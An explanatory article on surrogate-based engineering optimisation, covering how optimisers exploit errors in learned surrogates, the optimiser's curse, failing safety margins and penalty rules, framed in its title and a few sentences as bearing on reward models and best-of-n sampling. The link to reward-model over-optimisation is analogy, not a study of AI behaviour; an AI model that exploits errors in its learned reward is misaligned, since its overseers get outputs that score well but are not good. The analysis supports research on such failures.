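# How Bayesian, genetic and swarm optimisers exploit errors in a learned surrogate under penalty constraints, and what this implies for reward models

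## Designing with a learned stand-in for the simulator

Surrogate-based optimisation is a way to design things when testing each design is slow or expensive. An engineer runs the test, usually a computer simulation, on a modest number of designs and trains a faster model, called a surrogate, on the results. A search algorithm (an optimiser) then uses the surrogate to look for the design with the best predicted performance. Engineers use the method for wings, car bodies, chemical reactors and traffic lights. Developers of language models do something similar when they tune a model against a learned score instead of human judgement.

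A well-known weakness of the method is that the optimiser favours designs that score well on the surrogate, whether because they are good or because the surrogate is wrong about them. If the error concerns a safety limit, the search can end on a design that looks cheap and safe but fails in the simulator.

### The true problem and its price

A design is a list of numbers, x: thicknesses, lengths, angles, settings. Let f(x) be its cost, and let g(x) measure a requirement, with the sign arranged so that g(x) ≤ 0 when the design meets it. For a water network that must keep a junction above some minimum pressure, g is the minimum pressure minus the actual pressure. The engineer wants to

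minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0.

Most real problems have several constraints, and a design is feasible only if it satisfies all of them. In *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model-Orchestrated Workflow*, Ito, Katagiri and colleagues at Honda (2026) imposed thirteen limits on the injuries a car's front end may cause to a pedestrian's leg.

Nobody has a usable formula for g in problems like these, so the engineer has to run a simulation or sometimes a laboratory experiment (Neufang, Pajak and colleagues, 2024, *Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering*). The simulations timed for *WingBench*, a benchmark for designing aircraft wings (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), took an average of 30.4 processor-core hours each. A learned aerodynamic model estimates the same quantities in about a second. The benchmark allows each search up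 to 4,096 queries to the learned model, which take roughly an hour. Simulating that many wings would take about 125,000 core-hours.

A "true evaluation" here means a run of whatever the surrogate imitates, which can itself differ from reality. The Honda team deliberately simplified its crash simulations by replacing the vehicle's detailed structure with springs and masses. Even a surrogate that imitated those simulations perfectly would be simplified in the same way.

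### Fitting the surrogate

In *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed the usual procedure for a Hyundai tailgate. They described the tailgate by thirteen dimensions and picked 200 combinations of them by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples evenly over the range of each variable. Five designs failed while the software was building the geometry, and six failed during the structural analysis. The team trained surrogates for mass and for bending under load on 151 of the remaining 189 designs and tested them on the other 38. The mass predictions were off by 0.03% on average and the bending predictions by 5.8%.

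With learned versions f̂ and ĝ in hand, the optimiser works on a substitute problem:

minimise f̂(x) subject to ĝ(x) ≤ 0.

Many optimisers cannot handle a constraint directly, so engineers add a penalty to the objective f for any design that breaks it. Often f needs no surrogate, because the price or weight of a design can be calculated from its dimensions. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) study this case, with a known objective and a learned constraint.

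Almost any machine learning model can serve as a surrogate. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, list the common ones, and four of them come up repeatedly:

- A Gaussian process predicts the value of a new design from its similarity to designs already simulated, and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
- A radial basis function model adds up many smooth bumps centred on known designs, with weights that make the sum match the known results.
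- A neural network passes the design's numbers through layers of adjustable weights. It copes well with large datasets but has no built-in measure of its own uncertainty.
- A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which cuts the design space into boxes and predicts one value per box.

The computation a Gaussian process requires grows with the cube of the number of data points, so people with large datasets tend to use neural networks instead (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Offline Model-Based Optimization*). They then estimate uncertainty by other means, such as training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, but those estimates can be less reliable.

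No choice of model makes up for having too little data on a complicated problem. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, fitted a Gaussian process, a radial basis function network and a large pretrained network called TabPFN to two test surfaces, each with only two input variables. With 20 training points, all three did well on the smooth, bowl-shaped surface and badly on the one full of dips. With 300 points, TabPFN captured the dips, while the Gaussian process still fitted worst.

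### False feasible designs

Comparing the surrogate's verdict on a design with the simulator's gives four possible outcomes.

| | Simulator: feasible | Simulator: infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate: feasible** | sound design | false feasible design |
| **Surrogate: infeasible** | missed design | correct rejection |

If the surrogate wrongly rejects a feasible design, the engineer may settle for one that is heavier or more expensive than necessary. False feasible designs are more dangerous because they violate a constraint that the surrogate predicts they satisfy (ĝ(x) ≤ 0 < g(x)). In Thind and colleagues' experiments, they include a pipe layout that leaves a junction below its minimum pressure and a reactor setting that falls short of the required production.

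Saves and colleagues combine the four counts into a single score for the surrogate, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which stays meaningful even when feasible designs are rare. The score is a sensible way to grade a classifier on a validation set, but a weaker guide to what a search will return. The optimiser discards every design the surrogate predicts is infeasible, then picks the design with the best objective value it can find among the rest. It can therefore pick a false feasible design even when the surrogate produces very few of them.

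The direction of the error matters as much as its size. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) presents surrogates for side impacts and checks the predicted distance between the door pillar and the centre of the car, which indicates how much space the occupant has left. Predicting more space than the simulation gives is unsafe, while an equal error the other way only makes the surrogate too cautious. The Hyundai tailgate surrogate made a large error of this harmless kind. For the lightest design the team verified, the bending prediction was off by 20.5%, compared with an average of 5.8% on the test designs, but the simulated tailgate bent less than predicted.

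Some failures fall outside the table. Two of the tailgate candidates exceeded the allowable stress by less than 2%. Lee and colleagues had no surrogate for stress during the search, so these were not strictly false feasible designs, which require a wrong prediction. The simulator can also fail to return a result. Of the 6,629 evaluation requests in WingBench, 4,009 produced no score, mostly because the software could not build a usable mesh around the wing or because the flow calculation timed out or crashed. A wing that received no score might still be sound in reality. The learned model often predicted strong scores where the simulation was unreliable, because its training data contained only converged runs.

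### Searching with and without access to the truth

In the simplest arrangement, the engineer trains the surrogate once, freezes it, runs the optimiser on it for any length of time, and runs the simulator again only at the end. Blank and Deb (2022), in *GPSAF*, describe this as the field's early practice. Its limitation, they note, is that with a competent optimiser the outcome depends entirely on the surrogate's accuracy.

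It is still common to search with a surrogate and simulate only a few of the chosen designs. *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling for Micromixing of Non-Newtonian Fluids in Sinusoidal Converging-Diverging Microchannels* (2026) concerns tiny channels for mixing fluids. Each search ran a genetic algorithm with 120 candidates for 200 generations, or about 24,000 surrogate evaluations. After all the searches, the researchers simulated one chosen design. *Graph Neural Network Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Structural Dynamic Response* (2025) reports good agreement in its final check, with a simulated displacement about 3% larger than predicted. The Honda search evaluated 500 designs and produced 35 that Ito and colleagues call "safety-compliant" based on predicted injuries, with full simulation of selected candidates to follow. Their 95% prediction intervals for the bending of the leg bones ranged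 from about ±18 to ±64 newton-metres. A design predicted to clear its limit by less than that could well exceed it, and the team recommends extra simulation for such cases.

The alternative is infill, in which the engineer simulates some of the optimiser's proposed designs during the search, adds the results to the training data and retrains the surrogate. If an error in the surrogate leads the optimiser to a design, simulating that design can correct the error. Han and colleagues treat the frozen case as infill with a budget of zero, which is useful because intermediate budgets are also possible.

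With infill, as Kim and colleagues explain, it is useful to test designs that the surrogate is unsure about, because the results improve the model. When the surrogate is frozen, those results come too late to help, so it is safer to stay near designs that the data already cover.

Bayesian optimisation normally includes infill. Its classic form, Efficient Global Optimization, fits a Gaussian process, uses the predictions and their uncertainties to choose a design, simulates that design, and fits again. Genetic algorithms breed new designs from good earlier ones, and particle swarms move a group of candidates towards the best places found so far. Both need many evaluations, so people often run them on a frozen surrogate.

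The algorithms don't require this pairing. Harada, Alba and Luque (2026), in *Green Optimization*, tuned the traffic lights of Málaga, Stockholm and Paris with a particle swarm and a genetic algorithm, each in two versions. In one, they trained a neural network once and simulated only the final best plan. In the other, they simulated the most promising candidates of every generation and retrained the network. The frozen version took less time and energy but was less accurate. In *A Multi-Agent System for Motor Design Optimization via an FEA-AI Hybrid Approach* (2026), a genetic algorithm searches on the surrogate alone in an inner loop, while an outer loop checks candidates by simulation and feeds the results into the next round. Bayesian optimisation can also run on a frozen model. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) lists it alongside evolutionary algorithms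 and gradient ascent as a way to search a surrogate fitted to a fixed dataset.

This means that naive comparisons can be misleading. Suppose Bayesian optimisation with a hundred simulator runs returns a safe design, and a genetic algorithm on a frozen surrogate returns an unsafe one. The difference may have nothing to do with the genetic algorithm itself, because only the Bayesian method had simulator runs that could reveal errors in its surrogate.

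Even a careful benchmark such as WingBench can give optimisers unequal access to information. All five of its baselines get 32 simulator runs, but four also get the 4,096 queries to the learned aerodynamic model and start from 62 earlier simulation results. The fifth, a Bayesian optimiser, gets neither. Yang and colleagues also include a cleaner comparison of three methods that generate wings with the same evolutionary algorithm and differ only in how they use the simulator's results. One ignores them, one uses them to choose among wings already generated, and one uses them to generate new wings.

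### A beam with a bad pocket

A toy problem shows how a surrogate can mislead a search in two different ways. A beam has thickness t, anywhere from 0 to 2. Its cost is its thickness, and it is safe when t is at least 1. So

f(t) = t and g(t) = 1 − t.

The best design is t = 1, where the constraint is active, meaning that the beam meets it with nothing to spare. The engineer knows the cost exactly but has only a surrogate for safety:

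ĝ(t) = −0.1 for t from 0.20 to 0.25, and ĝ(t) = 0.9 − t everywhere else.

The surrogate is slightly optimistic almost everywhere, by 0.1. In one narrow pocket it is badly wrong, and predicts that a very thin beam is safe. Three thicknesses matter:

| Thickness and cost | Predicted ĝ | True g | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.1 | 0.8 | the surrogate's global optimum, false feasible |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.1 | a nearby false optimum |
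| 1.00 | −0.1 | 0 | the true optimum |

This surrogate is decent by ordinary standards, since it classifies 92.5% of the thickness range correctly. The pocket raises its average error only from 0.10 to about 0.12, but moves the predicted optimum from 0.90 to 0.20. The problem can't be detected from the predicted value alone, because ĝ is −0.1 both in the pocket and at the true optimum.

With a single variable, an engineer could plot ĝ and see the pocket. That quickly stops being possible as variables are added. The thirteen-dimensional box of tailgate designs has 8,192 corners, and the team had 189 usable designs to cover the corners and the space between them.

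On the frozen surrogate, a perfect optimiser returns t = 0.20. The final check gives g = 0.8, and the beam is one fifth as thick as it should be. A weaker method that starts at t = 2 and reduces the thickness in small steps would stop at 0.90, which is also unsafe, but only narrowly. The perfect optimiser gives a worse design here because it is more effective at finding the surrogate's errors.

Infill adds the simulator result at t = 0.20 to the training data. If retraining removes the pocket but leaves the small bias, the next search returns t = 0.90. A second simulator run there gives g = 0.1, and if the surrogate then shifts by 0.1, the third proposal is t = 1.

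## Why the selected design is worse than its predicted score

A design chosen on a surrogate usually turns out worse than predicted, even when the surrogate has no error as bad as the pocket in the beam example. Some of the shortfall comes from picking the best of many noisy predictions, some from searching where there is little data, and some from lowering the objective until a constraint has no slack left. These causes don't depend on the search algorithm.

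### The optimiser's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler gave the optimiser's curse its name in 2006. Suppose there are N options, and option i has a true value μᵢ and an estimated value Vᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ. The estimates are unbiased, so each error εᵢ averages zero. Let w be the option with the highest estimate (the winner) and b the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's estimate is too high on average:

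V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as w, and the right one holds because w has the higher estimate. The last term is the error of an option fixed in advance, so its average is zero. The average of the first term, the disappointment, must therefore be zero or more. It is more than zero if the errors ever let an option other than b win.

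The same bias affects costs with the sign reversed. The average of a minimum is never above the minimum of the averages, so the lowest predicted cost is too low on average. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive this bias for decisions optimised on data and relate it to overfitting. In their 40-dimensional portfolio problem with 100 data points, the portfolio's average cost on the data used to choose it was lower than its true cost.

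The curse is at its worst when all the options are equally good, because then the errors alone decide the winner. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the winner's error is the largest of N random draws. The chance that all N draws fall below some value v is F(v)ᴺ, where F(v) is the chance that one of them does. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected overestimate:

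| Number of equally good designs | Expected overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 1,000 roughly doubles it, and halving σ would cancel nearly all of the increase. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call the effect a "selection tax" and prove that it is at most 2σ√(ln N) when the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. They also give cases in which it grows at that rate, so a more careful proof could lower the constant but not the rate. Best-of-n sampling is the same kind of selection, because it keeps whichever of a language model's n outputs a reward model scores highest.

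### When the designs really do differ

Real candidates aren't equally good. Suppose their true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. The predictions then have variance σ² + τ², of which σ² comes from error. A design's predicted lead over the average, V − m, divides in the same proportions:

expected error = σ²/(σ² + τ²) × (V − m)

expected true lead = τ²/(σ² + τ²) × (V − m)

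If the designs' true scores vary as much as the surrogate's errors (τ = σ), on average half of any predicted lead is error. The design with the highest predicted score out of 1,000 has an average predicted lead of 4.6σ and an average true lead of 2.3σ. If the true scores vary three times as much as the errors, only a tenth of the lead is error, or about 1σ for the selected design.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking every estimate towards m by the appropriate factor and choosing the highest shrunken value, which removes the average disappointment. Ben-Haim objects that this requires knowing the distributions first. If σ is the same for every design, the shrinkage doesn't change which one is chosen. It only gives the engineer a more realistic expectation.

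The curse also fades more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported as the options' true values move further apart. For three options with evenly spaced true values, their 2006 paper put the expected disappointment at 0.22σ when the spacing was 1σ. Smith and Winkler (2007) raised that to 0.54σ in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a reader led them to an error in the simulation. At a spacing of 2σ, the best option is selected 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.21σ.

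Extra search does no harm in the model so far. The winner's true value rises with N, though more slowly than its predicted value, so an engineer who searches longer gets a better design, but one that falls further short of its prediction.

### What the simple model leaves out

Real surrogates violate the independence assumption most badly. A surrogate is usually a fairly smooth function, so two nearly identical designs get nearly identical errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of correlated errors with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, taken here as 1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the winner is overrated by 0.5 on average. That average falls to 0 if the errors always have the same sign and rises to 1 if they always have opposite signs.

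If the designs' errors are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation ρ, every figure in the table is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the best of a thousand equally good designs is overrated by about 1σ instead of 3.24σ. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) also finds that the bias is essentially zero when the correlation is close to 1. N in the formula therefore counts independent draws, not surrogate evaluations. For a genetic algorithm that evaluates 24,000 designs, many of them near-copies, N is far smaller than 24,000.

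High correlation between the surrogate's errors reduces the selection effect, but it doesn't make the predictions accurate. The small bias in the beam example is the same at every thickness, yet it still led to an unsafe beam. Correlated errors also make it useless to check a design against its neighbours' predictions. In the beam example, the surrogate predicted that every thickness in the pocket was safe.

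The simple model also gives every design the same σ. Suppose that, of 1,000 equally good designs, 990 lie close to the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other ten lie far from any data and have errors with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent, one of those ten is selected about 95% of the time, and the selected design is overrated by nearly 8 on average. If each of the ten is actually worse than the others by 2, one of them is still selected about four times in five, so extending the search to include them makes the result worse.

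### Searching where the data run out

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, describe this problem in the design of inductors and transformers for high-frequency chips, where every true evaluation is a slow electromagnetic simulation. Their optimiser minimises J, the mismatch between a component's response and the target response. Sometimes the chosen layout has a predicted J near zero but a simulated J far above zero, even though the surrogate was accurate on held-out designs. They call this the "optimization illusion" and attribute it to searches that leave the region covered by the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated curves have similar shapes, but the simulated peak is shifted far enough to miss the target. They don't measure how often this happens.

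Their account of sampling helps explain why the best designs have so few neighbours in the data. Latin hypercube sampling spreads geometries evenly, but most of them cluster around ordinary performance and few fall near the limits, where the optimiser searches.

A design can be far from the data even when every variable is within its permitted range. If a tailgate gets lighter as each of its thirteen dimensions shrinks, the search moves toward the corner where all thirteen are smallest, until a constraint stops it. A design chosen uniformly at random has a one in ten trillion chance of having every dimension in the smallest tenth of its range.

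Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, measured the error at such places. The designs were for power modules, which switch electric current in vehicles, and varied in three layer thicknesses and the choice among four ceramics. Yeh ran 60 simulations, trained the surrogates on 48 of them, and later simulated a selection of the optimisers' designs. The predictions of warping were accurate, with an average error of 0.5%, but the surrogate for stress in the ceramic was optimistic by up to 26% at the edges of the design space. None of these selected designs had lower ceramic stress than the best one already in the database. The simulated stress depends on how finely the simulation divides the material, so the 26% is only indicative. Still, the same optimisers, working from the same 60 simulations, found a serious weakness in the stress surrogate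 and none in the warping surrogate.

Designs near or outside the surrogate's training data can still be useful. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) compares oil-reservoir plans optimised on a surrogate with plans optimised on the physics model. The larger gaps came mainly from plans near or beyond the edge of the training data, but even those plans were close enough to the optimum to be good starting points for refinement. In one of the three problem cases, part of the gap came from the optimiser settling in a different local optimum.

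### Why a good test score doesn't settle it

Engineers normally judge a surrogate by its accuracy on held-out designs, often using R², the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for. If 10,000 designs have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a surrogate predicts every value exactly except that it scores the worst design slightly above the best, its R² is 0.999. A random test of 500 designs has a 5% chance of including the bad prediction, but an optimiser that searches all 10,000 always picks it.

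Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate's R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when the design it scores highest is the worst candidate available. They also show that, if a surrogate badly overrates a fraction p of designs, the probability that the highest-scoring of N candidates is one of them can be as high as roughly Np, capped at 1. An error that affects one design in a thousand therefore has a negligible effect on a random test but is likely to determine which design is selected in a search over a thousand.

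These are worst cases, and an accurate surrogate will often choose well. Ma and Zhao fitted 432 surrogates on three tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate. In the least favourable condition, the rank correlation between R² and the value lost by trusting the surrogate was 0.33. They also ran a test that imitated the search, in which the surrogate picked a winner and they then evaluated its true value. The correlations for this test were between 0.80 and 0.99, depending on the testing budget.

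More data of the same kind may not help either. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* reviews results by Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer on functions that are easy to learn on average and easy to minimise once known, yet impossible to minimise well from samples. In one example, a family of bowl-shaped (convex) functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum value with any realistic number of samples. Random samples are enough to predict the value of nearly every design, but the location of the minimum depends on how the variables divide into hidden groups, and the samples contain almost no information about the part of the grouping that matters for finding it.

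The functions in those proofs are deliberately awkward. For several standard algorithms, the same work shows that a surrogate is good enough if it is accurate at the designs the algorithm visits, even if it is badly wrong elsewhere. But those designs depend on the surrogate, so nobody can list them before training it.

In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on how often a surrogate ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. The bound has four parts. Three are familiar from ordinary machine learning: the error on the training data, the flexibility of the model and the limited number of samples. The fourth measures the mismatch between the training designs and the near-optimal ones, and collecting more designs from the same source does not reduce it. They conclude that no method that relies on a fixed dataset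 can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation when the good designs lie far enough from all the data.

### Designs on the edge of a constraint

Cost and safety usually pull in opposite directions, so the cheapest feasible design tends to have at least one active constraint. That makes it unusually sensitive to error. If the best design is at a smooth minimum, missing it by a small distance δ raises the cost only in proportion to δ². On an active constraint, an optimistic error of 0.01 in ĝ produces a violation of 0.01, and even a much smaller error makes the design infeasible.

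The optimiser can also stop at different points on the predicted boundary. Where the surrogate is optimistic, this boundary lies outside the true one, and the region between them often contains cheaper designs. Minimising the cost therefore tends to lead the optimiser to the optimistic stretches of the boundary.

One obvious defence is to accept a design only if ĝ(x) + q̂ ≤ 0, where q̂ is a safety margin. Split conformal prediction is a standard way to choose q̂. The engineer simulates random designs not used in training and records how far the true g exceeds the predicted ĝ for each. With 99 such calibration designs and a target of 90%, q̂ is the 90th smallest of those errors. A fresh random design then has a 90% chance of being "covered", meaning that its true g is no higher than ĝ + q̂. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the surrogate is, but only if the fresh design comes from the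 same random source as the calibration designs.

An optimiser's answer doesn't come from that source. Thind and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that a margin can have exactly the promised coverage while any proportion of the returned designs, from none to all, is infeasible. Their example fits in a unit square. A design is a point (u, v) with both coordinates between 0 and 1, and random designs are uniform over the square. The true constraint and the surrogate are

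g = u + v − 1 and ĝ = v − 1.

The surrogate leaves out u, so its error g − ĝ equals u. For random designs that error is uniform between 0 and 1, so a margin that covers 90% of them is about 0.9. The constraint with this margin added then allows any design with v ≤ 0.1.

Now let the cost be βu − v, where β varies from one problem to the next. Every such cost rewards a large v, so the optimiser always goes up to the line v = 0.1. On that line the true constraint is g = u − 0.9, and the sign of β decides where the optimiser stops:

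- If β is positive, the optimiser prefers a small u and returns (0, 0.1). There g = −0.9, and the design is comfortably feasible.
- If β is negative, it prefers a large u and returns (1, 0.1). There g = 0.1, and the design is infeasible.

The failure rate is therefore the share of problems with a negative β, which can be any fraction. Raising the coverage to 99% moves the line down to about v = 0.01, but the same problems fail, so the optimiser returns an infeasible design just as often. The violations shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, so a larger margin helps in this example if small violations are tolerable.

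The same designs fail even when the surrogate is sometimes pessimistic. Thind and colleagues show this by using ĝ = v − 0.5 instead, which is too high as often as it is too low. The margin falls to about 0.4, but the line stays at v = 0.1.

### How much coverage survives in practice

A surrogate that ignores an important variable is an extreme case, so the experiments are a better guide than the theorem to the size of the problem. Thind and colleagues tested the margin on a methane reactor, the Williams–Otto chemical plant and Hanoi's water network. For each, they ran five repetitions with 200 different objectives. The table gives the average share of returned designs that broke the true constraint.

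| | No margin | 90% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The same margins worked as intended on random designs, covering between 89% and 94% of them. In six of the fifteen runs, adding the margin increased the number of violations, though only by one to three in 200. In two of those six, the margin was slightly negative, so it loosened the constraint. The surrogates were already conservative because the training procedure made them overestimate g at most of the training points. Even so, on every benchmark, more than a third of the returned designs were infeasible.

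A separate experiment measured coverage on the methane and Williams–Otto problems, with two kinds of surrogate and two kinds of margin. In all 30 runs the margin covered about 90% or more of random designs, but in 26 of them it covered less than 90% of the returned designs, and in the worst run only 17%. A returned design on the padded boundary is infeasible if and only if the margin does not cover it.

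Being near the boundary did not fully explain the loss. Thind and colleagues tested random designs about as close to the padded boundary as the returned ones, and coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points higher on the random designs in almost every run. The surrogate was mostly reliable near the boundary, but the optimiser had found the exceptions. When the researchers added a term to the objective that pulled the search towards a safe interior point, coverage recovered as the pull grew stronger, reaching 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

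The four runs that kept their coverage were all on the methane reactor and used a surrogate written as a formula, with a margin that grew where a second model predicted larger errors. The neural-network surrogate with the same kind of margin fell short every time. A constant margin set for 99% coverage protected all the formula's returned designs, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse than with the 90% margin. The neural network still fell short of its target.

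### Why reweighting the calibration data fails

Statisticians usually correct for calibration data from the wrong distribution by reweighting them. If thick beams are twice as common among the designs to be tested as among the calibration designs, each thick calibration beam counts double when the engineer computes the margin. In 2022, Clara Fannjiang and colleagues extended this method to cases where a model's predictions determine which designs get tested, which seems to be what this problem needs.

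The method only works if the calibration source could have produced the designs that the optimiser returns. In the unit square, every returned design lies on the line v = 0.1. A line has no area, so a random point in the square has zero probability of landing on it, and no weight can turn a sample with no points on the line into a sample from the line. Thind and colleagues prove this (Proposition 2) for any problem in which the learned constraint is active for at least some of the returned designs, provided the surrogate's errors vary continuously. In their later experiments, the constraint was active for 64% of returned designs on the methane reactor and 70% on the Williams–Otto plant.

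Giving extra weight to calibration designs in a thin band around the boundary probably wouldn't work either, because the margin covered most random designs near the boundary and still missed many of the designs the optimiser returned. Whether the margin covers a returned design depends on where along the boundary the optimiser stops, which in turn depends on the objective. Thind and colleagues therefore calibrate on designs the optimiser has returned, each of which requires a true evaluation.

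## How penalty terms pass on the surrogate's errors

A safety margin moves the predicted boundary, but an optimiser still needs a rule for designs that fall outside it. The usual rule is a penalty, which the mathematician Richard Courant proposed in the 1940s.

A large enough penalty can keep the search away from unsafe designs if the simulator checks every design. On a surrogate, the penalty depends on the predicted violation, which is zero for unsafe designs that the surrogate wrongly predicts are safe, so the engineer cannot exclude those designs by making the penalty larger.

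### The common rules

Let vᵢ = max(0, gᵢ) be the amount by which a design breaks constraint i, which is zero if the design meets the constraint. The rules differ mainly in how much of this information they use.

| Rule | How it scores or compares designs | What it keeps about violations |
|---|---|---|
| Static linear penalty | f + λ Σ vᵢ | their total size |
| Static quadratic penalty | f + λ Σ vᵢ² | their size, but small ones cost almost nothing |
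| Adaptive penalty | either of the above, with λ changing during the search | their size and the search's recent progress |
| Death penalty | f if feasible, otherwise infinity | only whether there are any |
| Feasibility-first ranking | feasible beats infeasible; lower f wins between feasible designs, lower Σ vᵢ between infeasible ones | their total size, but only for comparing infeasible designs |
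| Stochastic ranking | lower f wins if both are feasible; otherwise a random draw decides whether to compare f or Σ vᵢ² | which design has the larger penalty, but not by how much |
| Augmented Lagrangian | f + Σ νᵢgᵢ + Σ vᵢ²/(2ρ) | their size, plus the slack in constraints the design meets |

A static penalty uses a fixed weight λ, and finding a good value takes trial and error. In *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, Deb (1998) tried several weights on the standard welded-beam problem, which has four dimensions and five constraints. He ran a genetic algorithm 50 times at each weight, with about 40,000 evaluations per run. At a weight of 1, 13 of the runs never found a feasible design, and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. With large weights, every run found feasible designs, but most finished more than 50% above the best known cost. The first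 feasible design to appear beat everything else in the population, and the search settled around it.

Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, describes the minimum penalty rule, which sets the penalty just high enough that no infeasible design scores best. The rule is hard to apply when only a simulator can locate the boundary of the feasible region. Too large a penalty harms the search because the best design often lies on that boundary and the path between feasible regions may pass through infeasible designs.

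Adaptive penalties adjust λ during the search. In *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems*, Yu, Picard and Ahmed (2024) start λ at 1 and multiply it by 1.5 after five iterations without improvement. One of the rules that Chugh, Sindhya and colleagues (2016) tested in *On Constraint Handling in Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization* divides λ by 3 when the number of feasible designs rises and multiplies it by 4 when the number falls. In *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization*, Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello (2011) point out that such rules react to the search's current behaviour, and nobody knows whether the change will still be useful later. If the constraint values came from a frozen surrogate, a rule like the one in Chugh's test could also react the wrong way, lowering λ as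 the population moved into a false feasible region because the count of "feasible" designs would rise.

The death penalty discards infeasible designs or gives them the worst possible score. It is simple, but it doesn't distinguish nearly feasible designs from hopeless ones. Coello Coello describes a slightly more informative rule that counts the broken constraints but ignores the size of each violation. On one test function, the first generation contained no feasible designs and most had similar scores, so the rule needed a separate search to supply its starting designs.

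Deb avoided having to choose λ by ranking feasible designs first. An infeasible design's score is its total violation plus the objective value of the worst feasible design in the population, so it always ranks below every feasible one. The method needs no penalty weight because it never trades the objective against violation, though Deb still rescales the constraints so that none dominates the total.

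In *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, Runarsson and Yao (2000) consider it too strict to always rank feasible designs first. Their method sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours in a list. If either neighbour is infeasible, it compares their objective values with probability 0.45 and their penalties otherwise. Some slightly infeasible designs with good objective values survive this way and can lead the search to better feasible ones. The probability of comparing objective values should stay below one half so that the ranking still favours feasible designs.

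The augmented Lagrangian works in rounds and keeps a multiplier νᵢ for each constraint. After each round, it adds gᵢ/ρ to νᵢ, with zero as the minimum, and halves ρ if the round's design was infeasible. If the search keeps breaking a constraint, the penalty for breaking it therefore keeps growing. Unlike the other rules, this one also lowers (improves) the score of a design that meets constraint i with room to spare, provided νᵢ is positive.

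Gramacy, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling an Augmented Lagrangian for Blackbox Constrained Optimization*, combined the augmented Lagrangian with Gaussian processes. On a two-variable test problem with three local optima, one version found the best of them in 99 of 100 runs. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) reports better results on the same problem from two methods that don't use a penalty, even though only the augmented Lagrangian had access to the true objective. It also notes that the multiplier updates require constraint values without noise.

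### Why no weight removes a false feasible design

When the search runs on a surrogate, each g in the table becomes ĝ. With a single constraint and a linear penalty, the score is

F(x) = f(x) + λ max(0, ĝ(x)).

A false feasible design has ĝ(x) ≤ 0 by definition, so its penalty is λ times zero and F(x) = f(x) for every λ. The true violation doesn't appear in the formula. If the design has a lower f than the true optimum, it scores better whether λ is 1 or 1,000,000.

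Runarsson and Yao's analysis of penalties leads to the same conclusion. For two designs a and b with penalty terms φ_a and φ_b before weighting, they define a critical weight at which the order of the two flips:

(f_b − f_a) / (φ_a − φ_b)

Two designs in the beam example have thicknesses of 0.10 and 0.90. Their costs differ by 0.8, as do their predicted violations, so the critical weight under a linear penalty is 1. Any larger weight ranks the thicker beam higher. If the surrogate predicts that both designs are feasible, both penalties are zero and no weight can change their order.

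Raising λ changes the scores only of designs that the surrogate predicts are infeasible. Some of these are unsafe, but others are sound designs that the surrogate has misclassified, and a larger λ makes the search less likely to return one of those. As λ grows without limit, the best-scoring design approaches the one with the best objective value among designs with ĝ ≤ 0, which is also what a perfect optimiser would return under the death penalty. Raising λ therefore enforces the surrogate's predictions more strictly but doesn't make them more accurate.

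The ranking rules have the same weakness. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that an infeasible design is feasible, both feasibility-first and stochastic ranking compare it with correctly predicted feasible designs on objective value alone. The augmented Lagrangian can be worse, because it rewards the infeasible design for slack that doesn't exist.

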